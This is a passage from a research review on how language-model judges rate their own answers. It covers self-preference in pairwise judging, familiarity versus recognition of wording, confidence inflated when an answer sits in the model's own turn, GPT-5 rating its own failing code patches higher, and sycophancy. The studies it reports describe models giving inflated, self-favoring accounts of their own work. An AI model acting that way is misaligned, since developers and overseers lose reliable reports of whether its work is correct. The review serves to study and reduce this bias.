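|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +41.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2.1 points | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.6 points | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge votes almost at random, so its own answers win nearly 50% of the time against a much stronger opponent, far more often than they should. Other models' poor answers benefit just as much. The larger judges give themselves about the right number of wins overall, but they still favor their own worse answers over comparable ones from other models.

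Reasoning ability made no clear difference on the panel's measure either. Of two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B overrated its answers by 4.8 points and QwQ-32B by 0.6. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B fell between them, at 2.6.

Another approach is to use pairs of answers of equal quality, so that a judge has no good reason to prefer its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval requests. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. A judge counts as favoring its own answer in such a pair only if it picks that answer in both orders. The bias is the rate at which the judge favors its own answer minus the rate at which it picks a designated answer from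 pairs written by other models.

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers 74.1% of the time and the designated answers 43.4% of the time, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, picking its own answers 19.3% of the time and the designated answers 42.2% of the time. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored others' and three were close to neutral. Therefore, not all language models prefer their own answers, at least when they compare answers of similar quality.

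The pairs may be less equal than the threshold suggests. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that counts as equal. If both undervalue a quality that a judge values, that judge can look biased for noticing it. Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased judges explain their reasoning before voting, which sometimes raised the bias slightly. The bias fell in all four when they chose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and a majority of those choices decided the vote.

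The medical ranking study by Ansari and colleagues has the most recent judges. Their bias averages +1.22 places relative to the outside judges' ranks, but it varies widely, from +0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A weak model could get a positive score by judging at random, since ranking the eight answers randomly would place its own at 4.5 on average. Outside judges put Qwen3.8-27B's answers at about 7, so its small bias could come from noise. But noise can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 while outside judges put them at about 4.7, close to the random average.

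The rate at which a judge ranks its own answers above others is a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but outside judges also ranked them first overall, so its bias was only +0.97 places. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its answers above just 30.2% of competing ones, but still placed them 0.73 places higher than outside judges did.

Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Dropping the scoring criteria made little difference. The bias also appeared in simulated consultations with patients, where it ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

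Accuracy was only one of five criteria in the medical study, alongside clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it remains possible that GPT-5.6 Sol detected real merit that the other judges missed.

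## Whether familiar wording passes for truth

Some judges vote for their own wrong answers more often than for other models' equally wrong ones, and wording is one possible reason. A model can predict the wording of its own answers unusually well, and a judge might rate an answer as good, or even as true, because its wording is easy to predict.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens,

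perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to that token after reading everything before it. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.25 and the perplexity is 2. If it gives the second token a probability of only 0.125, the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

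A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model chose tokens it rated as probable. Other writers sometimes choose words the model would rarely choose, which raises the perplexity. Related models share some habits of word choice. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge other models' answers to open-ended requests. The judges' average log-probability per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from their own family and about 4 for answers from other families.

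### Familiarity and recognition

Wording could lead a judge to favor its own text in two main ways. The familiarity hypothesis is that judges reward predictable text whoever wrote it, and favor their own only because it is usually the most predictable. The recognition hypothesis is that a judge detects that a text is its own and favors it for that reason. If a judge compares its own text with another that is equally predictable, it should have no preference under the familiarity hypothesis but still favor its own under the recognition hypothesis.

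Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), gave pairs of news article summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In each pair, the model being tested had written one summary, and another model or a person had written the other. Separate prompts asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. It also preferred its own summaries more than their quality seemed to justify, since human raters chose them over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%.

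Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. This also held for articles from a second news collection not used in training.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model that has learned to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote might also pick it when a similar prompt asks which is better. But models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, which is some evidence against this explanation. Recognition was much weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 then nearly always answered that it hadn't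 written the summary, even when it had. P(True) likewise involves judging one answer at a time, so recognition may matter less there than in comparisons.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued the same year, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, that models favor their own responses because the wording is familiar. They used chatbot conversations in which people had voted for the better of two responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each response was to the judge, and compared how often each response won. Most of the models they could test favored the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than people. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their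 own responses about as often as other models' responses.

This suggests that authorship itself made little difference, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't include GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges, in this test because they had no access to its token probabilities. Favoring predictable text also doesn't always produce self-preference. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, favored such text more strongly than people did but slightly undervalued its own responses.

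Both studies measured judgments of quality, not truth. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's response first explains that it can't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5's starts the list at once. GPT-4 preferred its own response and the human voter preferred GPT-3.5's, but neither response is truer than the other.

### Later evidence for each explanation

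Awuni and colleagues estimated how much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family is associated with the predictability of the text. On average, judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. In a regression that accounts for measured quality and length, adding the predictability of the two answers reduced the coefficient for a shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still statistically significant. They don't interpret the 61% as a causal share, since a common cause, such as related models holding the same beliefs, could make related text both more predictable and more highly rated.

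*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) comes closer to judgments of truth because it pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, sometimes in different languages. The judge's preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity between the two answers. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in preference that perplexity accounts for, roughly 9% to 16%.

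The evidence on whether models recognize their own text is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models by asking each whether it had written a given text. Most scored below the 90% they would have gotten by always answering no. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they did about as well as chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found above-chance recognition in some models. It also cites an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to identify their own answer chose the one that seemed best.

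That last result affects how to interpret every correlation between recognition and preference. If a model labels whichever answer it prefers as its own, preference would cause the apparent recognition rather than result from it. Panickssery and colleagues ruled out a different kind of reverse causation, in which training improved the summaries and so made them easier to recognize.

The effect of an explicit label is also separate from the effect of recognizing a text's wording. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that familiarity can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical text.

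### Judging one criterion at a time

Pombal, Rei and Martins studied judgments closer to P(True). Their judges see one response and one criterion, such as "no commas", and decide whether the response meets it. Twelve models each wrote a set of responses, then judged all twelve sets. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, a program checks the criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, each criterion is that the code passes a particular test case, and running the code shows whether it does. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. It has no answer key for these judgments, so Pombal, Rei and Martins used the majority verdict of five models instead.

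They measure self-preference by dividing a judge's false acceptance rate on its own failures by its average rate on failures of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The table shows seven of the twelve, with the difference between the two rates added:

| Judge | Own failures accepted | Unrelated models' failures accepted | Difference | Ratio |
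|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | +36.1 points | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | +16.6 points | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | +15.8 points | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | +13.0 points | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | +19.9 points | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | +1.4 points | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 points | 0.83 |

The ratios make careful judges look especially biased. Llama 4 Maverick accepts most failures from any model, so its ratio is much smaller than GPT-oss-120B's, even though its difference in percentage points is larger.

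The effect was weaker on the other two benchmarks. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On HealthBench, the ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5, and five judges were stricter with their own failures than with those of unrelated models.

GPT-5 fails few test cases, and the ones it fails tend to be hard to judge. To allow for this, Pombal, Rei and Martins compared it with one other strong model at a time, using only test cases that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the comparison doesn't rule out that GPT-5 makes the same errors when judging code as when writing it.

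### Matching for length, perplexity and recognition

Pombal, Rei and Martins also tested three properties of the responses that might explain the preference. Length had a clear effect in programming, where the average ratio across judges was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own responses and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are probably harder to check, so errors can pass more easily. The effect of length was small on HealthBench, and there was no steady trend on IFEval.

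They could measure perplexity only for the nine judges with downloadable weights, which excludes GPT-5 and the Claude models. For each judge, they divided all the responses it was given into four equal groups by perplexity. They then compared the judge's own failures with other models' failures within each group. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio within a group should be close to 1.

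For the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on IFEval (0.89 to 1.03). Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the preference in programming. On the other two benchmarks, little or no preference remained at matched perplexity, but most of these nine judges had shown little on those benchmarks before matching.

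The matching is only approximate, because a quarter of all responses covers a range of perplexities, and a judge's own responses may still be the most predictable within it. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own responses to give reliable ratios.

In the recognition test, each judge classified responses as its own or not. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own responses that they correctly identified and 0.72 for those they missed. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval. The programming result fits the recognition hypothesis, but the same result could occur if judges labeled code as their own because it looked correct.

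### Changing the words and keeping the claim

An experiment can separate these causes better by changing an answer's wording but not its claim. Mahbub and Feng did this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each answer had a chosen option and a short explanation, and the judge had to pick the correct answer from two. This is a judgment of truth, although the style of the explanation could influence it.

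In the first test, an outside model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. All five of the main judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Four further judges also improved. One of them, Mistral-Small-24B, chose the right answer 26.8% of the time before the change and 33.5% after it when its own answer was wrong, and the other three gained about 3 points each. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered explanations. The changes affected a judge's verdicts more when the altered answer was its own than when it was comparing answers from two other models.

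It is less clear that the synonyms worked by hiding the author. Mistral-Small-24B identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time even before the change, yet it chose its own wrong answer in nearly three-quarters of the relevant cases. The synonyms may have worked partly by making the text less predictable. They also led some judges to reject their own right answers more often, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy over all the pairs with one right answer fell by 2.8 points.

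Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further because both answers were now in the judge's own words. Instead it rose, and judges got better at picking out their own answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, a judge picks the one it agrees with. The judge may also have weakened the other answer when paraphrasing an argument it didn't accept.

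In a third test, the researchers swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's original wrong answer with the other model's explanation and the right answer with one the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the right answer, while the two weaker models became less likely to do so. So an explanation in a strong model's own words can sometimes outweigh its earlier choice.

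Much of the preference in this setting also has little to do with authorship. Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading test with equally wrong answers from other models as a control. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, which was 6.5 points above the control rate. Two smaller models showed no excess over the control.

Another way to hold belief constant is to compare texts based on the same facts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed choices by five older models between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But a model chose its own text 1.9 points more often than the text's general appeal would predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin,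 who discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, also reanalyzed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which the models' own passages restated what they already believed. In that experiment, the advantage for a model's own text was much clearer, though passages from related models had a similar advantage.

### Short factual answers

Wording can't influence judgments of short factual answers nearly as much. Any model that knows who directed *Fight Club* will write "David Fincher", so the answer has almost no style to recognize.

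Familiarity is hard to separate from belief when an answer is a single token, because the answer's perplexity is then 1 divided by the probability that the model would write it. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that belief gives "Sydney" both a low perplexity and a high P(True). A correlation between the two therefore wouldn't show that the model had mistaken familiar wording for truth.

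A better test would keep the claim fixed and vary how predictable the words are. If a model gave a P(True) of 0.80 to "USA" and 0.70 to "U.S. of A." as answers to the same question, the wording would explain the 10-point difference. Awuni and colleagues call for a similar test on longer answers that varies predictability and holds quality constant.

The available evidence suggests that familiar wording has only a small effect on how models judge short answers. Żatuchin cites an experiment that found self-preference on prompts about style but not on prompts about facts. In Mahbub and Feng's study, where every answer came with an explanation, replacing two words changed the four additional judges' accuracy on their own errors by only about 3 to 7 points. By comparison, Llama-3.1-70B's average P(True) exceeded its accuracy by 31 points on questions with a single right answer. These figures measure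 different things, but familiar wording alone is unlikely to explain overconfidence of that size.

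## Judging an answer placed in the model's own turn

Moving an answer from the user's turn to the model's own doesn't change its wording or what the model knows. If the model then rates the answer as more likely to be true, the increase can't come from familiar wording or from a false belief that affects both the answer and the judgment. Several experiments have found such an increase, though its size varies widely with the model, the task and the form of the question.

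### The same option in two turns

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the most direct test, on six instruction-tuned open-weight models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Each model judged all four options for every MMLU question, with each option shown in two transcripts. In one, the user asks the question, the model's turn contains an answer such as "Answer: B", and the user then asks about that answer. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the answer and the request for a judgment.

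The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer was placed in the model's own turn. The figures are averages over the six open models, except in the second row.

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | +15.8 | +18.1 | +26.8 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | +7.6 | +11.2 | +22.2 |
| MMLU without listed options | +7.5 | +16.5 | +19.6 |
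| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +19.5 | +10.1 | +13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | +9.4 | +8.0 | +10.9 |

On MMLU with listed options, confidence rose for all six open models with all three methods, but by very different amounts. Stated percentages rose by 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and by 35.4 for the larger Qwen model. The ranking of the models also changed with the method, so it is hard to say which are most prone to the effect. The larger Qwen model had the smallest increase in P(True), at 7.0 points, while the smaller Gemma model had the largest, at 31.2.

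On GSM8K, the effect nearly disappeared for the larger Qwen and Gemma models. They changed by at most 8.5 points with any method, and usually by less than 4. The problems may be easy enough for these models to check directly, or their confidence may already have been too high to rise much.

Only one of the four MMLU options can be correct, but the models' confidence in them added up to far more than 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's own turn and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's turn. Moving an answer to the user's turn reduced the excess, but the models were still quite lenient toward every option.

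### Answers the model did not choose

Selection can't have produced the effect, because most of these options were not the model's own choices. The model assigned some wrong options almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's turn, so it had enough knowledge to reject them. It still assigned them as much as 60% when the transcript showed them as its own answers.

The averages are also a poor guide to ordinary use because the options were forced. Ordinarily, a model judges an answer it chose, which it will usually have rated as likely already. An answer with a P(True) of 0.95 in the user's turn can gain at most 5 points when moved to the model's turn, but an answer with a P(True) near zero can gain far more.

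The two prompts also differ in wording. In the own-turn version, the user tells the model to answer the question and later asks whether "your answer" is correct. In the user-turn version, the user introduces a question "(with answer)" and asks about "the answer". The measured difference therefore combines the effects of the turn, the word "your" and the instruction to answer. The user-turn version also contains no earlier exchange, so the experiment can't show whether repeating the answer in a user turn later in the same conversation would be enough to produce the difference.

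### Judging a patch the model has just written

Khullar and colleagues studied answers that the judge had produced itself. They used SWE-bench, a test in which models write patches (changes to source code) to fix reported problems in real software. Running each project's own tests shows whether a patch works. The models then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale under three conditions:

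- in a fresh context, with the patch in a user turn
- in a follow-up question, with the patch in the model's previous turn
- in the same response as the patch

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and to 0.89 when the rating was part of the same response. Counting ties as half, the chance that a failing patch would outscore a working one rose from about 1% to about 8% in the first case and 11% in the second.

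The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. This is worse for a developer than an equal rise in both, which a higher acceptance threshold could offset.

Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, and its AUROC was 0.99 even when the transcript presented them as Claude's own. This comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so Claude could be less prone to the effect. But Khullar and colleagues also had each of their models rate patches by the others, and ratings rose mainly when the judge and the author were the same model. A developer who tests a self-review system on stored patches from another model could therefore miss the problem.

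The multiple-choice results were weaker and less consistent. The models rated every option, chose one and then rated all the options again. Khullar and colleagues checked whether the chosen option's rating rose more than the others, because a similar rise for every option would only show that the models rated more generously the second time. Models tended to raise the rating of their own choice, but not all did. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because the judged material in their question-answering tests didn't come from the model itself. That explanation fits their essay tests better than multiple choice, where the model picks the option.

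### Seeing a first answer again

A related experiment shows or hides the model's earlier answer while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models questions such as whether a city's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3, then used a second prompt to let them change their answer. The transcript above this prompt either showed the first answer in the model's turn or replaced it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from another, fictitious model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

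Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of each answer letter, after adjusting these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on other questions. This differs from P(True) because the model chooses between two answers instead of judging one. The measure also let the researchers record the model's initial confidence without leaving any trace of it in the second prompt, which is impossible with human subjects.

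Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the model its answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer. Confidence also rose by about 0.20 in the larger Gemma 3 27B and by 0.14 in GPT-4o.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model with an ideal observer that starts from the model's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. Blank advice gives no information, so confidence should stay the same on average. Gemma 3 12B's confidence was only 0.001 above the ideal when its first answer was hidden, but 0.210 above it when the answer was visible. Showing the answer again added no evidence, because the initial confidence already reflected what the model knew.

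Three further experiments tested possible causes:

1. The model might copy its earlier answer without reading the question again. The researchers gave Gemma an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and replaced some of its answers with wrong ones. It changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was still taking the question into account.
2. Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge stored in the model. The researchers invented cities and put their latitudes in the prompt, so all the information was in the text. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).
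3. Any visible answer might have the same effect, whoever gave it. The researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed visible answers 33.2% of the time and hidden ones 31.3% of the time, so the effect was gone.

The third result is strong evidence that the apparent source matters, because the same letter had no such effect when the prompt attributed it to another model. The effect has limits, however. In the first experiment, Gemma usually dropped answers that were easy for it to identify as wrong, even though they appeared in its own turn.

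### Authorship stated in words

Telling a model that it wrote an answer seems to affect its judgment of correctness much less than placing the answer in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues showed models patches in a fresh context and either said that the judge had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote them. The average ratings of security risk usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. This evidence is only indirect because the models didn't rate correctness.

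Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested stated authorship more widely by having 40 model versions rate the reliability of identical answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were 0.105 points higher on average when the prompt attributed the answer to the judge instead of another model, a difference of less than 2% of the scale's range. Compared with giving no author, attributing the answer to the judge raised ratings by 0.058 points and attributing it to another model lowered them by 0.047, though the second difference was not statistically clear. Part of the apparent self-preference may therefore come from judges rating answers lower when they are attributed to other models.

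The result was similar on reasoning questions with known answers, where the models rated correctness directly. In a group of 18 model versions, the judge's own label raised ratings by 0.102 points compared with the other label. But when the models had to choose a final answer after seeing a wrong one, accuracy was only 0.11 percentage points higher with the own label (95% interval −1.25 to 1.45). The difference was also small and statistically unclear in two other groups of models. A label can thus raise an answer's rating without making the model noticeably less likely to correct it.

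Labels have a larger effect on matters of taste. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models rated sets of story elements, such as characters and events, on a seven-point scale. Sets labeled as the judge's own selection scored 0.43 points higher than sets labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made the selection. The same judges rated research proposals on a ten-point scale. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Feasibility is closer to a factual question than novelty or excitement is, so the story result may not carry over to judgments of truth.

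Telling a model that it wrote a text can matter more when the text is an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer MMLU questions. After a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option. The same model had written that argument in another session, on their instructions. The models switched answers in 48.7% of cases when no author was given, and in 55.7% when they were told that they had produced the reasoning themselves in an earlier session. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 7.0 for GPT-5.1, but less than 1 point for two of the others.

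This result does not fit well with the idea that models simply stand by their latest answer. The latest answer was correct, and attributing the opposing argument to the model moved it away from that answer. However, the experiment did not test attributing the argument to another model, so some of the increase could come from adding any note about where the reasoning came from.

### When the judge can see the reasoning

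Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning stays in the conversation, a model judging its own answer also sees a long argument for it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) separated the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of having the answer in the model's own turn. Three Qwen3 models answered short factual questions and judged each answer immediately afterwards. Each model also acted as a separate judge of answers it had generated, sometimes seeing the reasoning and sometimes only the answer.

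Tu and colleagues report accepted errors as a share of all answers. The table divides those figures by the share of wrong answers to give false acceptance rates:

| Model | Judging right after answering | Separate judge, reasoning visible | Separate judge, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 48.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9% | 58.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% | 74.1% | 77.4% |

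For the two smaller models, a separate judge that saw the reasoning accepted almost the same share of errors as the model judging its own answer directly. Hiding the reasoning lowered that share by 6.3 points for one model and 12.0 for the other. In these cases, the reasoning, not the model's role in the conversation, seems to have been persuasive.

Qwen3-32B doesn't fit this account. It accepted the most errors when it saw only the answer and the fewest when it judged its own answer directly. All three models also gave yes-or-no verdicts without working through the question again, and such verdicts can miss an effect of framing on confidence.

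Other tests by Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.0% of a set of answers when it saw the original reasoning, but only 61.0% of the same answers when the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning.

Stronger judges could sometimes use the reasoning to find mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, while 23.2% were actually correct. But every judge accepted more answers when it saw reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than Qwen3-8B. A judge that doesn't know the answer has difficulty telling good reasoning from persuasive reasoning.

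### Commitment, consistency and wording

The models in the MMLU and latitude experiments saw only a letter, so persuasion by visible reasoning can't explain those results. Psychology offers two other explanations. People often value an option more once they have chosen it, and they try to keep later statements consistent with earlier ones. Khullar and colleagues compare the framing effect to this kind of commitment. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as self-consistency, in which a model implicitly treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it.

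The two explanations are harder to separate for a language model than for a person. A model that reads a transcript usually has no record of its earlier choice apart from the text, so any commitment it has must come from seeing an answer in its own turn, whether or not it produced that answer. The results with forced MMLU options favor an explanation based on consistency with the transcript, because the models had never chosen most of those options.

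The code results seem to show the opposite, because the effect was strongest for patches the judge had really written. Both results could hold if a model accepts the transcript's attribution unless the text contains evidence against it. A single letter contains no evidence about its author, while a long patch by another model may contain many choices that the judge would not have made. Researchers could test this by placing other models' answers of increasing length in the judge's turn and checking whether the effect weakens.

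Staying consistent with an earlier answer can be rational. A reasoning model may have worked for some time before answering, and many systems remove that reasoning from later turns. The visible answer is then evidence of work that the model can no longer see. But this can't justify higher confidence in an option that the researchers inserted, or the increase in confidence in the latitude experiment, where the initial confidence came from the same brief answer.

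Prompt wording may still explain part of the gap. Khullar and colleagues argue that if the wording of their fresh-context prompt caused the harsher ratings, the gap should have been just as large for other models' patches. It often vanished for those patches, so wording can't explain most of their result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have no equivalent control. The small effects of stated authorship suggest that "your answer" adds only a little to confidence, but a direct test would use the same possessive in both transcripts.

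More reasoning before the judgment doesn't reliably remove the effect. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of its own code and found no consistent improvement. For judgments of correctness, more reasoning might help where a model can check the answer step by step, as Gemma did with even numbers, and help less where the answer depends on recalled facts.

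### Why deference to users would have the opposite effect

Models often shift their answers toward what a user says, a tendency called sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a user's false claim influenced models about as much when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would see it. Politeness toward the reader therefore doesn't fully explain the influence.

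Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in the user's, and they conclude that sycophancy can't be the main influence on these judgments. If deference to users determined confidence, models should be more confident in an answer in the user's turn. A follow-up question about how confident the model is in "your answer" might also sound like a hint of doubt, which would lead a deferential model to lower its confidence.

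However, their experiment gives the model little reason to defer to the user, because the user message supplies an answer without saying that the user believes it. A message such as "I'm sure it's B" could raise confidence in that answer enough to cancel or reverse the framing effect. The result shows only that deference doesn't outweigh the framing effect when a user presents an answer neutrally.

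Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can hold too firmly to an answer it sees in its own turn and still give too much weight to criticism of it. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while agreeing advice moved it only about 1.10 times as far. If the model were simply deferring to the adviser, we would expect it to overreact to both. After opposing advice, the model abandoned 85.0% of its hidden answers but only 39.2% of its visible ones.

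### Moving the answer out of the model's turn

Since the transcript's layout causes part of the inflation, changing the layout should reduce it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This requires no retraining. The table compares the average expected calibration error on MMLU:

| Model and placement | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
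|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, answer in own turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer in user turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |

The change reduced the average calibration error with every method. On the verbal scale, the instruction-tuned models became better calibrated than their base models, but with P(True) their error was still about twice that of the base models. In some cases the change had little effect on calibration. For the smaller Qwen model, P(True) fell by 16.4 points on average, but the calibration error fell by only 0.002.

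These figures probably overstate the benefit of moving a model's chosen answers out of its own turn. Three-quarters of the judged options were wrong, so almost any method that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its chosen answers and its confidence in them averages 85% when they appear in its own turn, making it overconfident by 5 points. If moving the answers lowered its confidence by 15.8 points, the MMLU average, it would become underconfident by about 11 points.

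Calibration also improved on the tests without listed options, by an average of 0.06 to 0.18 depending on the test and method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the GSM8K answers as self-generated, which makes that test closer to ordinary use. The code experiment gives even better evidence that the fresh context helped GPT-5 distinguish its working patches from its failing ones, because a uniform drop in confidence can't raise an AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99. Khullar and colleagues note that a follow-up question is simpler to build and can take less computation, since the system can reuse earlier computation from the conversation.

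A fresh context has also helped models review their own work. In an experiment summarized in *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 24.6% in the session that produced the work. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the original study, found that a second review in the same session didn't help. Only 21.0% of the errors reported with a second review were real, compared with 26.2% with a single review. The benefit of a new session therefore didn't come merely from looking again, though reviewers performed poorly in both settings.

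Removing the conversation doesn't change the model's knowledge. Jin and colleagues found that judges favored their own errors even in fresh contexts with authorship hidden. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than other models' wrong answers to the same questions, without being told who had written either. A weak judge may also find an answer just as convincing as before if the system copies the original reasoning into the new context along with the answer.

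## Failing to correct one's own errors

A model's failure to correct an error in its own answer is evidence that it overrates the answer only if it didn't detect that something was wrong. Self-correction, a model's attempt to find and repair errors in its own answer without outside feedback, requires the model to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and produce a better answer. Only the first step is a judgment about whether the answer is true. Similarly, a student can know that a proof fails without being able to find the gap or close it.

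### Detecting an error and fixing it

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and repair separately on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Li returned each model's wrong solutions to it, asking in one prompt whether the solution was correct and in another for a corrected version:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected in one attempt | Corrected within three rounds |
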